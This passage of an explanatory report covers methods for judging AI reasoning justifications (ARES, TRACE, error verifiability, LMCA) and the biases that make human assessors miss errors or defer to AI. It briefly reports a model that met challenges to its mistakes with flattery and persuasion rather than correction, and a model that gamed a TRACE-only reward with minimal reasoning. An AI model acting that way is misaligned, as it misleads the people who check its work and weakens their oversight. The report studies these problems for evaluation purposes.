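where α is one possible selection of the earlier claims, Pr(α) is the probability of that selection, C(α) is the set of claims it keeps, and E is the entailment model's answer. A chain with three base claims has 4,096 possible selections by its tenth derived claim, so ARES uses a random sample of them.

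The number of runs, N, should be at least ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²), where m is the number of derived claims. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated score is then within ε of its true value. For ten derived claims, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this gives ln(400) / 0.02, or about 300 runs.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2 × exp(−2Nε²). Summing this probability over m claims and setting the total to δ gives the bound. The number of runs grows slowly with the length of the chain, reaching about 415 for a hundred derived claims, but halving ε quadruples it. In practice, ARES makes far fewer calls to the model because it reuses answers when the same selection comes up again.

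### Where ARES helps

You et al. tested ARES on four datasets. PRMBench contains mathematical solutions, some with errors added, and DeltaBench contains long chains of thought. They built the other two, ClaimTrees, which has chains of abstract rules, and CaptainCookRecipes, which has cooking steps that must follow one another. The scores below are macro-F1 scores for GPT-4o-mini. Macro-F1 balances missed errors against false alarms and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect steps, with 1 being a perfect score.

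| Dataset | ARES | Judging each claim from all earlier claims | Model judge rating the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |

The other baselines either evaluated each claim using only the base claims or compared claims in pairs using ROSCOE and ReCEval, two older sets of metrics.

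ARES had its largest advantage on ClaimTrees, where one missing rule undermines everything after it. In one example, a chain derived "SG" using a rule that was not on the list of rules, then used a genuine rule to go from SG to "C6". The model accepted C6 when judging from all earlier claims, because SG was among them. ARES had already dropped SG, so C6 scored zero. On chains of 50 steps, ARES scored 0.89, while the model judge scored 0.39, down from 0.80 on chains of five steps.

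On PRMBench, a plain model judge did as well as ARES or better. The two methods were practically level with GPT-4o-mini, but with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the judge scored 0.675 and ARES 0.636. A process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, scored 0.749 by itself and 0.736 as the entailment model inside ARES. You et al. explain that errors spread less in naturally occurring reasoning, and that annotators do not always label the errors that do spread. Across GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B on all four datasets, ARES had the highest F1 in four of the eight comparisons. ARES suits long chains with many dependent steps, but a plain judge may be enough for a short justification.

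They also used the scores to choose between an original PRMBench solution and an altered, incorrect one. When the methods used only the final step's score, ARES chose correctly 66 percent of the time, and the other methods between 6 and 31 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the low figures presumably reflect ties that counted as failures. When the methods averaged the scores of all the steps, the method that judged each step from all earlier claims did best, at 79 percent, compared with 73 percent for ARES.

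### What the guarantee covers

The bound on N holds for any entailment model, even a useless one. If a model returns 1 for every claim, including the claim that the soup shortage caused the slowdown, ARES gives every claim a score of 1 with no sampling error. The theorem guarantees that averaging more runs would not change the score much, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are right.

You et al. say their method gives "certified statistical guarantees" of soundness. They call a derived claim sound if earlier sound claims support it, and they take the base claims for granted, so a chain with false premises can be sound in their sense. They acknowledge that a poorly calibrated entailment model makes the scores unreliable, and they found that Qwen3-4B often accepted claims it should have rejected.

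Even a sensible model can produce misleading scores if its scale is too coarse. In one version, the model chooses from seven labels, which the software converts to probabilities, such as 1.0 for "very likely" and 0.8 for "likely". Suppose each of ten steps has a true strength of 0.95 and gets no support if the previous claim is missing. The last claim should score 0.60, but it scores 1.0 if the model labels every step "very likely" and about 0.11 if it labels every step "likely". The sampling guarantee holds in both cases.

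*LogicTrack* (2026) also lets each step rely only on premises and conclusions that have already passed. But it checks each step with a logic solver, so a merely probable step like the one to (3) would presumably fail, as it would in VeriCoT.

### Leaving a claim out is different from supposing it false

ARES can give the wrong probability even if the entailment model always returns the true probability of a claim given the premises it receives. In this example, (1), (2) and (4) are base claims with a prior of 1, so ARES always keeps them. The model returns 0.885 for (3), so ARES keeps (3) in 88.5 percent of runs. In those runs, the model returns 0.95 for (5).

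In the other 11.5 percent of runs, (3) is missing from the premises, but nothing in them implies that it is false. The model still has the timing and the rule about rollbacks, from which it can work out that (5) has a probability of 0.852. The average is therefore

0.885 × 0.95 + 0.115 × 0.852 = 0.939

The correct calculation has 0.10 in place of the second 0.852 because it uses the case where the release was not the cause. ARES instead uses the case where the premises leave open whether it was. A stricter entailment model might return 0 whenever (3) is missing, because the stated premises would no longer connect the release to the slowdown. The score would then be 0.841.

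One remedy is to replace a dropped claim with its denial, which gives 0.852. But this works only if the model's number is the probability that the claim is true. You and colleagues note that a claim can lack support without being false. For example, the story about Sarah's run does not imply that she lives in Philadelphia, but it is not evidence that she lives elsewhere.

Dropping a claim can also raise the score of a later one. Suppose the justification includes a warning that the release changed the database, but the base claims do not support it. The entailment model might give the warning a probability of 0.10, so ARES would drop it in nine runs out of ten. If (3) is certain, and the model gives (5) a probability of 0.05 with the warning and 0.95 without it, then (5) scores 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86, even though the warning could easily be true.

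Dropping an unsupported premise is cautious when the premise supports the conclusion, but dropping a defeater removes an objection that somebody should check. ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes cannot reveal this problem, because their rules and ingredients only help to derive later claims. An evaluator who uses ARES should score the chain with and without each defeater, and investigate any that greatly changes the score.

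### Criteria for reasoning traces

Support from earlier claims is only one of the things that evaluators look for in a reasoning trace, which is another name for a written chain of thought. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort the criteria in use into four groups:

| Criterion | Question about a step | How the web-service justification could fail |
|---|---|---|
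| Groundedness | Does it agree with the information supplied? | The user's log puts the slowdown at 13:50 |
| Validity | Is it free of errors, given the earlier steps? | The system calculates that the slowdown came fifteen minutes after the release |
| Coherence | Have earlier steps supplied what it needs? | The system recommends a rollback without having said what caused the slowdown |
| Utility | Does it help to reach the right answer? | The system lists the release's new features |

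"Validity" is used more loosely here than in logic. Some researchers count a step as valid only if the earlier steps entail it, while others require only that it not contradict them. Neither definition measures inductive strength. The step to (3) is reasonable but fails the first test, while blaming the soup shortage passes the second.

The second definition goes back to two sets of metrics from 2023, ROSCOE by Golovneva and colleagues and ReCEval by Prasad and colleagues. ROSCOE includes scores for how well each step matches the problem, whether a step contradicts it, and how grammatical and fluent the text is. ReCEval adds a measure of whether a step brings new information that helps reach the answer. Both check correctness by comparing claims in pairs, so they can miss errors that depend on several premises together, such as an error in claim (5), which needs both (3) and (4). ROSCOE is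 still in use. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) reports better ROSCOE scores as evidence that its method improves reasoning traces, but two of the four scores are for grammar and fluency, which have no bearing on how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

One measure of a step's utility compares the probability a model assigns to the right answer with and without that step. If the step raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.50, the score is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. This has the same form as the logarithm of the ratio measure of support, but it measures the step's effect on a model, and an irrelevant hint could have the same effect.

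A method that works for one criterion may not work for another. Lee and Hockenmaier found that evaluators good at judging validity were usually good at judging coherence, but that their scores for validity and groundedness were only weakly related. Models trained to predict whether a step leads to the right answer were also worse at detecting invalid steps than models trained on labelled errors. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) used a single model judge to rate traces on four similar criteria. Its ratings for internal consistency, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, while its factuality ratings were largely separate. The three qualities may in fact go together, or the three ratings may all reflect one overall assessment of the trace.

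Most of these metrics also penalise a model for revising a conclusion. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a wrong step followed by a proper correction scores badly on validity and utility, even though withdrawing a conclusion can be the right response to a defeater.

### Structure, hedging and right answers

Kim and Yang (2026) score the structure of reasoning with a metric named TRACE (Toulmin-based Reasoning Assessment through Constructive Elements), which is unrelated to Chang and Chang's record format of the same name. A small language model labels each sentence with up to eight roles. Six come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument: claim, data, warrant (the link from data to claim), backing for the warrant, qualifier and rebuttal. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, cover a model's checks on its own work.

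The score is 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C. V is the average score of the individual sentences. A sentence scores 1 if its labels match an approved combination, such as a claim alone, and otherwise gets partial credit for the overlap. C rises with the share of good transitions between sentences, such as from warrant to claim, and falls with the share of bad ones, such as from one qualifier to another.

TRACE penalises hedging by design. A claim with a qualifier gets 0.5 because only one of its two labels matches the approved label "claim". If the labelling model labels (1) and (2) as data, (4) as a warrant, and (3) and (5) as qualified claims, V is 0.80. Deleting "probably" from both claims would raise V to 1 and the total score by 0.14, but make the argument worse. A sentence that only raises an exception gets zero for V, although it can raise C if a claim resolves the exception.

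Kim and Yang report a correlation of 0.741 between TRACE and accuracy, and conclude that logically sound reasoning leads to better answers. Each of the 273 data points is an average for one of seven models on one of 39 benchmarks, so the correlation does not show how well TRACE judges a single argument. Kim and Yang also tried many sets of good and bad transitions and kept the one with the highest correlation, so the correlation would probably be lower on new benchmarks.

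Question difficulty could explain much of the rest. Models tend to be more accurate and less hesitant on easy questions, so confident prose would accompany right answers even if neither caused the other. The pattern can reverse when several models answer the same questions. On two years of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek R1 answered 92 percent correctly and had a TRACE score of 0.581, while GPT-OSS 20B answered only 65 percent correctly but had a higher score of 0.623.

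Even a perfect correlation with accuracy would not show that TRACE identifies good arguments, because bad arguments can have true conclusions. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8 percent on one set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adds that a wrong intermediate step can cause trouble later even if the final answer is right, for example when an AI agent acts on that step.

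Two of Kim and Yang's examples show the problem. In one, a model argued that oxygen reacts faster in acidic solutions because protons can speed up such reactions. This was a false generalisation and the answer was wrong, but the trace scored 0.86. In the other, a model had to diagnose a young man who had been withdrawn for six weeks and believed aliens were sending him messages through his television. The model noted that the case mentioned no stressor, which counted against a brief reactive psychosis, and that schizophrenia requires more than six months of symptoms. It correctly chose schizophreniform disorder, but its trace scored only 0.42.

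The second trace compares the main rival explanations and gives a reason for rejecting each one, which the web-service justification does not do. Kim and Yang still treat the second trace as hesitant and poorly structured.

TRACE was more useful in training. Rewarding a small model for accuracy and length raised its score on school mathematics from 74.8 to 77.9 percent, and adding TRACE to the reward raised it to 84.7. But when TRACE was the only reward, the model's reasoning shrank to one claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. When Kim and Yang also rewarded length, the model produced well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. Rewarding correct answers as well reduced both problems, but that requires a known correct answer, which an engineer who hasn't yet tried the rollback doesn't have.

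## What human assessors miss

An engineer who hasn't yet tried the rollback has to decide whether to trust the justification for it. People make predictable mistakes when they judge justifications like this. They accept a step because the prose reads well or because they already believe its conclusion. They overlook causes and exceptions that the text leaves out, and they defer to an AI system on questions they would have answered correctly without it.

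Most experiments on how people judge AI output use mathematics or factual questions, which have known answers. Psychologists have studied everyday reasoning that is closer to blaming a software release for a server slowdown because of the timing, but they have mostly used material written by people. Applying either kind of evidence to an AI system's diagnosis of a slow server is therefore partly extrapolation.

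### Prose that reads well

People tend to judge a text true if it is easy to process, as Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on the limits of human review. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz isolated this effect by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether they were true.

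Readers seem to treat ease of reading as a sign that a claim is familiar or well founded. This can be reasonable with human authors, since someone who writes clearly about a subject often understands it. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so fluency is a much less reliable sign in their output.

A friendly tone has a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which users trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) also found that a warm tone made people agree more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Both studies concern trust in information, so the claim that tone also makes people accept weak steps in an argument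 is an inference, though a modest one.

The studies differ on how much checking tools help. Liao and Sundar found that such tools can make users more sceptical, while Yazan and colleagues found that people kept relying on the chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Some users always checked and others never did. Because the people who most need an optional tool may ignore it, a team that wants its engineers to check the release log should require the check.

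### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of error verifiability, which is how well a justification lets readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater, either a person or a language model, judges whether an answer is correct under two conditions. In the answer-only condition, the rater sees the question and the answer. In the answer-with-justification condition, the rater also sees the justification.

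The correctness of the answer and the rater's answer-only verdict together define four cells:

| | Right verdict from the answer alone | Wrong verdict from the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | True positive (TP): rater accepts it | False negative (FN): rater rejects it |
| The answer is wrong | True negative (TN): rater rejects it | False positive (FP): rater accepts it |

For each cell, one calculates the share of verdicts that are right when the rater can read the justification. The balanced metric is the average of the four shares:

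v_bal = (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP) / 4

If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a rater who accepts everything it writes has a raw accuracy of 90 percent without catching a single error. On the balanced metric, that rater scores 1 in both cells for correct answers and 0 in both cells for wrong ones, for an average of 0.5. A rater who rejects everything also scores 0.5, though with a raw accuracy of only 10 percent.

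Splitting each row by the answer-only verdict separates the effect of the justification from the difficulty of the question. If the same rater judges under both conditions and the justification never changes a verdict, the scores are 1 in the left-hand column and 0 in the right-hand column, so the average is again 0.5, however good the rater is. With each cell counting equally, the average rises above 0.5 only if justifications correct a larger share of the rater's mistakes than the share of correct verdicts they overturn.

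Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on 40 competition-style mathematics problems, ten from each of four cells as judged by model raters. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them. Their accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152 in each condition, which could easily be chance. The study therefore doesn't show that justifications make people less accurate, but it also gives no sign that they helped these students, who had passed a placement test and could work out many of the problems themselves.

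The three model raters had more to gain from the justification than the students did. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy rose from 0.550 with the answer alone to 0.848 with the justification. When they could reason first, they reached 0.850 with the answer alone. An engineer who knows the servers well may be in the students' position, while a manager who doesn't know them may have to rely on the justification.

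### How preference training changed the verdicts

Zhu and colleagues used the model raters for their larger tests because the raters agreed moderately well with the students. They let the raters reason first in the answer-only condition but not when the justification was available, because this setup matched the students best. The scores therefore reflect both the difference in reasoning time and the effect of the justifications.

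One test examined preference training, which teaches a model to write responses that people or other models prefer. The table gives the results for a small model, Tulu3.1-8B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 0.659 | 0.822 |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted at first (FP) | 0.717 | 0.602 |
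| Wrong answers that raters rejected at first (TN) | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| Correct answers that raters rejected at first (FN) | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Correct answers that raters accepted at first (TP) | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Balanced metric | 0.854 | 0.823 |

The model was right more often after the training, but its wrong answers were harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training polishes every justification, removing cues that could reveal an error. Their other results fit this explanation. Across two models and four benchmarks, 14 of the 16 scores for wrong answers fell, while the score for correct answers that raters had initially rejected rose in all eight comparisons. The raters had become more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. The balanced metric fell on GSM8K but rose on the other three benchmarks, where the gains on correct answers outweighed the losses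 on wrong ones.

There is another possible explanation. A model that improves from 66 to 82 percent has probably stopped making its easier mistakes, and those that remain may be on questions where errors are harder to spot. Sorting by the answer-only verdict removes only part of this difference. A better test would compare wrong answers to the same questions before and after training.

The same doubt applies to the comparison of seven models, in which more accurate models usually had lower scores. On GSM8K, raters caught far fewer of the errors made by Qwen3, which was right 98 percent of the time, than of those made by OLMo2-7B, which was right 75 percent of the time. Half of Qwen3's score thus depends on about 2 percent of its answers. One exception is Llama4-Maverick, which was right 90 percent of the time on MATH500, a harder mathematics benchmark, but had the highest score of the seven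 there.

### What helped raters catch errors

Changing the presentation did little to help. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in a more formal style or in simpler language. All three versions lowered the balanced metric on GSM8K for all three models tested, and the effects on MATH500 were small and mixed. Making only the least confident answers sound less certain did no better than making every answer sound less certain. A tidy layout can still help an assessor organise a check, as it did with the web-service justification, but the assessor still has to carry out the check.

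Adding information worked better. In one method, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same question and rewrote it to point out disagreements. This raised the metric by 0.024 to 0.083 on the two mathematics benchmarks, but did not consistently raise it on factual questions. Factual questions needed a stronger model to check each claim and mark the doubtful ones, which raised the metric by 0.026 to 0.086. For the web service, an assessor could do the equivalent by asking for several independent diagnoses, investigating where they differ, and then checking the stated times against the logs. The mathematics figures are not a reliable guide here, because several diagnoses could all omit the same cause.

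Error verifiability should also be interpreted with care when conclusions are only probable. Suppose ten arguments each give their conclusion 90 percent support, and one conclusion turns out to be false. A reader with no other evidence should accept all ten. The balanced metric would give this reader 0.5, even though the reader judged every argument correctly.

### Conclusions that are easy to believe

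Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. One invalid argument was: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could still hold if every addictive thing were a cigarette.

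| Share of people who accepted the argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89 percent | 56 percent |
| Invalid | 71 percent | 10 percent |

Believability made a difference of 33 percentage points for valid arguments and 61 for invalid ones. A common explanation is that people look hard for a flaw when they dislike a conclusion and stop early when they like it. This would explain why they caught most of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions but few with believable ones.

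These people were judging validity, which doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true. When an argument makes its conclusion only probable, prior belief can legitimately matter, because the posterior depends on the prior. Assessors err when they count the prior twice, first as a reason to believe the conclusion and then as a reason to rate the step highly. An engineer who already blames the release may call the timing "strong evidence" without asking how often slowdowns follow releases by chance.

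One way to counter this is to replace the release with a less believable cause, such as the soup shortage, in the same argument. The engineer then has to say what makes the release different. A good answer would mention that releases change the software and that the company's records link them to past slowdowns. Neither fact is in the justification, so the exercise shows how much of the argument the reader has been supplying.

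### Causes that the text never mentions

An argument can look complete because the reader has nothing to compare it with. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for causes such as battery, fuel and ignition problems and a last branch for "all other problems". They asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had attributed 39 percent of failures to those three branches, so the second group should have given "all other problems" about 47 percent, but they gave it only 14. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

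The web-service justification is like a diagram with a single branch. A reader may give too little weight to traffic, disks and the network because the justification doesn't mention them. Suppose this raises the engineer's prior for the release from 30 to 60 percent. With a likelihood ratio of 18, the posterior goes from 88.5 to 96 percent, although the engineer has learned nothing new about the servers.

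In 2010 Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found that people neglected alternative causes when predicting an effect from a cause, but not when inferring a cause from an effect. The engineer might therefore think of other causes if asked "What caused this slowdown?" but forget them if asked "Would this release have slowed the service?" The car diagram experiment shows that people can also neglect alternatives when diagnosing a problem, at least when they are given a list of causes that looks complete. Both experiments predate modern chatbots, but AI justifications often supply such a list.

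The simplest remedy is to list rival causes before reading the justification and give each a probability, with some left over for causes not on the list. The engineer might allow 30 percent for the release, 30 for traffic, 15 for hardware, 15 for the network and 10 for anything else. Even if these numbers are rough, when the justification makes the release seem almost certain, the engineer can ask which evidence made each of the other causes less likely.

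### True premises and a missed exception

An undercutting defeater is easy to miss because the engineer can confirm both times in the logs without discovering the peak-hour schedule. To find it, the engineer has to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false, which people often fail to do.

Michael Doherty and colleagues showed this in 1979. They asked participants to imagine finding a pot on the sea floor and deciding which of two islands it came from. Participants could ask how common each of the pot's features was on either island. A likelihood ratio requires both islands' figures for the same feature, but participants tended to ask about several features on one island.

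But people readily take a possible exception into account once someone mentions it. In 1989 Ruth Byrne told people that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she does have one to write. Ninety-six percent concluded that she would study late. When Byrne added that the woman will study late in the library if it stays open, only 38 percent drew that conclusion. The added sentence reminded people that the library might be closed, although Byrne hadn't said that it was.

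These results suggest that people have more trouble thinking of an exception than seeing why it matters. Neither experiment used AI justifications, but the same is likely to be true of people who assess them, since an engineer who hears about the peak-hour schedule will see the problem at once. Critical questions can remind assessors of such exceptions.

### Deferring to an AI assistant

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant helps people catch what they miss. Its 3,957 questions came from eight datasets and covered facts, reasoning, bias, emotional conversations, deceptive models and unsafe plans by AI agents. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the study took their most common answer as the committee's.

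Without help, the committees were right on 62.5 percent of the questions, compared with 65.3 percent for Anthropic's model Sonnet. The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions, so anyone who could always tell which of the two to believe would have been right on 78 percent.

One kind of assistance showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order. For every 1,000 questions, the results work out as follows:

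| | Committee right without help | Committee right with Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| All 1,000 questions | 625 | 617 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the share of Sonnet's errors on which the committee was right fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. The second kind of assistance used Google's Gemini to split each question into smaller tasks and answer those it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 percent, but the share of Gemini's errors on which people were right fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would call the second method a success and miss this drop.

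People may have adopted the model's answer. On one dataset about deceptive models, when the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another was right, only 11 percent of those who picked a candidate picked the right one. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so the wrong answer or its rationale must have been more convincing. Gemini's method often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96 percent of the smaller tasks.

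Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish that the assistance caused the changes. They also counted a model as wrong if its separate benchmark answer was wrong, but that answer was not always the advice people saw. On two datasets, the benchmark models could search the web and the assistants could not. Still, the results on unsafe plans show the same pattern. People recognised 89.7 percent of detailed unsafe plans without help, and 81.2 or 84.9 percent with it. Such plans are a better comparison for a rollback than mathematics problems are, because judging them involves working out what would probably happen.

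Wrong advice can also make people more confident. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news report, describes five experiments that Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Those who received wrong AI advice were right only a third as often as others, but more than twice as confident. The researchers chose hard questions and bad advice, so the experiments show how far deference can go but don't measure how often it does harm.

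Arguing with the assistant may not help, so an engineer who doubts its diagnosis would do better to open the disk log. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes, and the model often responded with persuasion instead of correcting itself. The more they objected, the more it used techniques such as flattery.

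An assistant that gives evidence without a verdict looks more promising. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. For the web service, the assistant could collect the release schedule, traffic figures and disk log, and leave the diagnosis to the engineer.

### A protocol for assessors

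The following protocol combines these countermeasures. Nobody has tested the whole protocol on defeasible arguments, so a team that adopts it should measure whether it works.

1. Judge the case before reading the justification. The assessor sees the question and the raw evidence, writes down an answer and gives it a probability. The assessor then sees the AI system's answer and records whether it seems right. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a human judgement first but did not test it, and Zhu and colleagues report that earlier measures of this kind reduced overreliance without making reliance more appropriate.

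2. List rival explanations, with a probability for "something else". For each rival, the assessor notes one observation that would distinguish it from the AI system's explanation. Heavy traffic, for example, should appear in the traffic log before the service slows.

3. Read the justification and give two verdicts. One is the probability that the conclusion is true, and the other is how well the stated reasons support it. The assessor should name the evidence behind any change from the first judgement, so that "it was well explained" doesn't count.

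4. Plant known flaws. The organiser takes past cases with known causes and removes a rival cause from some justifications, or puts an undercutting defeater in the logs without mentioning it in the text. The flawed versions should be as fluent as the originals. Some should have true conclusions, and some of the sound-looking originals should have false ones, so that assessors can't succeed by judging the conclusion alone.

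5. Report detection rates separately for right and wrong answers, before and after the assessor reads the justification.

Planted flaws also help to estimate how many real ones remain, as comparing two reviewers' lists does. If assessors find 12 of 20 planted flaws and nine real ones, there are probably about 15 real flaws in total, or more if the planted ones are easier to find. Naito notes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of them, so a test with many planted flaws may overstate how well people do in ordinary work.

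Suppose an engineer follows the protocol on 200 AI diagnoses of past slowdowns, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong:

| Diagnosis and first verdict | Number | Right verdicts after reading the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted at first | 120 | 117 |
| Right, rejected at first | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong, rejected at first | 24 | 15 |
| Wrong, accepted at first | 16 | 2 |

The engineer's overall accuracy rises from 72 to 82 percent, and the balanced metric is 0.62, above the 0.5 for justifications that change nothing. But the engineer now catches only 17 of the 40 wrong diagnoses, down from 24. Neither summary figure shows this loss, so the report should include all four rows. It should also give the uncertainty, because 17 out of 40 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 29 to 58 percent. To test whether a new review procedure raises that rate by ten points, the team would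 need several hundred wrong diagnoses.

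## Using expert ratings and model judges

A team can count wrong diagnoses only if it eventually learns what caused each slowdown. But AI systems also write justifications for answers to questions whose correct answers nobody can look up, such as whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory or which plan for governing AI would work best. Error verifiability can't be used for these questions because it requires knowing which answers are right. Instead, a team can ask experts to rate the arguments, or it can use a model judge (a language model that rates other models' output) after comparing the judge's ratings with those of experts.

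### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers rarely settle a debate, but both sides often agree about which arguments matter. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests rating arguments instead of conclusions, and rating each argument in the context of what it responds to.

In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that our intuitions about cases like the trolley problem depend on more than consequences, or that the theory has problems with infinite amounts of good. Both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them. If she has limited her claim to finite cases, the second is nearly irrelevant, and a rater can see this without knowing whether utilitarianism is true.

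Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), consists of short texts that take a position, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of the critiques. The 2025 version had 951 critiques, about half of them written by models. The positions come from books, blogs, philosophy coursework and other sources, on topics from decision theory to politics. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

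| Rating | Question |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what the critique argues? |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one objection? |
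| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

The rubric gives no credit for strength to appeals to authority, or to complaints that a position is unjustified if they don't say where. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers a critique's correctness but usually not its strength. Hedging doesn't lower strength either, though it does lower the TRACE score for reasoning structure. "This may be wrong, because..." is as strong as "this is wrong, because..." if the reasons are the same.

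One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all her beliefs are true; so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The first critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. The second critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1. The two critiques share the conclusion that the argument fails, but only the second gives a good reason for it.

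### Why LMCA multiplies strength by centrality

Centrality measures how much of a position depends on the claims a critique attacks. Suppose a position says that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50 percent chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z. Z then has a probability of 75 percent. If X were false, the probability of Z would fall to 50 percent, a loss of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. A critique that only half refutes X has a strength of 0.5, so it refutes about 1/3 × 0.5, or one sixth, of the position.

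It is often unclear how to divide the credit between the two ratings. Another position in LMCA praises approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets voters be honest without thinking about strategy. The critique imagines a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. Voting for both A and B seems most honest, but if she is confident that C will lose, she should vote only for A. Four experts rated this critique:

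| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Fourth | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The first two raters seem to disagree about both centrality and strength, but the products of their two scores are almost equal and their overall ratings are identical. A rater who thinks the critique targets approval voting as a whole will find it central but not very strong, while one who thinks it targets only the claim about strategy will find it strong but less central. Multiplying the scores removes the effect of this difference in interpretation, but not every disagreement, as the fourth rater's product shows.

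The product is also connected to the formal measures of strength, because the rubric has raters estimate what share of an argument's effect on belief a critique removes. In the web service example, the timing raised the probability that the release was at fault from 30 to 88.5 percent. Given the peak-hour schedule, the timing raises that probability only to 32.5 percent. A critique that pointed out the schedule would therefore remove about 96 percent of the argument's effect, for a product of 0.96.

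That assumes the schedule is real. LMCA's raters check factual claims only when that is easy, and otherwise go by how likely the claims seem. This works for philosophy, where arguments rarely depend on records, but an engineer would have to look at the schedule before giving the critique 0.96.

### Scoring a judge against an expert

LMCA has two main ways to score a judge. The weighted loss adds up the differences between the judge's ratings and the expert's:

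loss = 0.5 × |difference in overall rating|
+ 0.2 × |difference in centrality × strength|
+ 0.1 × |difference in clarity|
+ 0.1 × |difference in correctness|
+ 0.05 × |difference in dead weight|
+ 0.05 × |difference in single issue|

If the expert rates the clarity below 0.5, the loss is instead half the difference in overall rating plus half the difference in clarity, since nobody can reliably rate the strength of a critique they can't understand.

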